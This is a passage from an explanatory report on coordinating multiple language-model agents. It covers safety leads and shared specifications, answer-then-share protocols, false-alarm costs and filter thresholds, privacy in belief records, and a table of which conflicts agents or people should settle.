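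The safety lead could change any part of the program, and the specification gave every agent the requirements for the whole system. Using both helped most reliably, although the average team still did worse than a single agent on the recommender task. The lead seems to have worked by restoring testing and repairs, while the specification made agents more cautious. A higher score has a drawback, because detecting more sepsis generally means treating more patients who don't have it.

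Group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points for Mythos Preview but slightly lowered it for Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help either, perhaps because an agent that never runs the whole program has little to report.

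Srinivasan and colleagues studied safety goals rather than conflicting notes, but the shop could apply the same idea by making an agent responsible for each open conflict. If the deployment agent is responsible for the dispute about the disk, it has to measure the disk or explain why it can't.

### Answering first or sharing first

Developers also have to choose whether agents answer before or after they see each other's work. If all the agents have the same evidence, it makes sense to collect their answers before they see each other's. Their errors are then more likely to be independent, and the record shows how many agents reached each answer without influence from the others.

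If the evidence is split among the agents, as in the hidden profile tasks or the shop's three logs, a vote on their first answers can be badly wrong, so they need to share what they know. But if they share conclusions along with the evidence, one agent's early guess may sway the rest.

A combined order avoids some of both problems:

1. Each agent privately records an answer, its confidence and its evidence.
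2. The software shows everyone the evidence, but not yet the answers.
3. Each agent answers again in private.
4. The software reveals both sets of answers, and the agents discuss any that still differ.

This requires at least two calls per agent before discussion begins, but it lets a developer compare each agent's two answers to see what the evidence changed. The developer can later distinguish those changes from the effect of other agents' opinions. Revealing private decisions can also correct false impressions of what the group thinks.

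No study described here tested this exact sequence, but several are relevant to parts of it. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy more when they told agents not to withhold dissent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents lost important facts and differences of opinion as they converged. It suggests keeping a shared record of evidence and adding a check before the group settles on an answer.

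However, having agents answer separately does not always preserve disagreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) examined policy questions with no correct answer, using agents that represented different values. It tested three designs based on the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. All three gave negative results with small models. Using a different model for each viewpoint worked better and greatly reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios tested.

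### The cost of raising every conflict

Each of these steps takes time. If the shop's agents raise thirty conflicts an hour and need two minutes to settle each one, they have no time left to repair the checkout. *SyncPlan* (2026), which concerns agents in fast-moving games, argues that repeated language model calls or several rounds of messages are impractical when the situation changes from moment to moment. LatticeMind reduces the delay by using simple rules first and calling a language model only for conflicts the rules can't settle.

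False alarms add to the work, especially when real conflicts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of notes really conflict. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest produces about 59 alerts, of which only 15 percent are real. Agents or people who check every alert may soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

A stricter check catches more problems but blocks more legitimate information. In a test of EB-MAS on 1,013 deceptive requests, one setting allowed unsafe responses to 6.7 percent of them and wrongly blocked 3.0 percent of harmless cases. A stricter setting reduced unsafe responses to 1.8 percent but blocked 18.7 percent of harmless cases. The right setting depends on the consequences of an error. The shop can tolerate a false alarm before it deletes files, but not before every notebook search.

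Belief records can also expose private information. If each agent works for a different person, a record of what each agent believes and why may reveal its user's health, finances or preferences. Two agents may be able to resolve a conflict over a meeting time by sharing only that one user is unavailable, without recording that the reason is a medical appointment where the whole team can read it.

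### When to ask a person

Agents can settle many disagreements themselves by taking another measurement. A person is more useful when new evidence can't settle the matter, when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the agents disagree about what matters most. The studies don't test a rule for when to involve a person, but the shop could divide conflicts as follows.

| Conflict | Who should settle it |
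|---|---|
| One note says the disk is full and another says it has room | An agent, by measuring the disk |
| Two agents propose different repairs, both easy to undo | The agent responsible for the repair |
| One agent wants to delete logs that another needs | A person, if there is no backup |
| Reopening now may lose some orders, but waiting will lose sales | The shop's owners |

The last conflict would remain even if the agents agreed on every fact. *EJAI* (2026), a system for public debates about data centres, handles such conflicts by giving the same evidence to two AI personas with different viewpoints. The second persona responds to the first, and the system summarises their positions side by side but leaves the decision to the public.

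The sepsis task required a similar choice. The software had to detect at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each untreated patient, the average cost would be at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose which one to miss. In a real hospital, agents should show the people in charge this calculation and ask which target to change.
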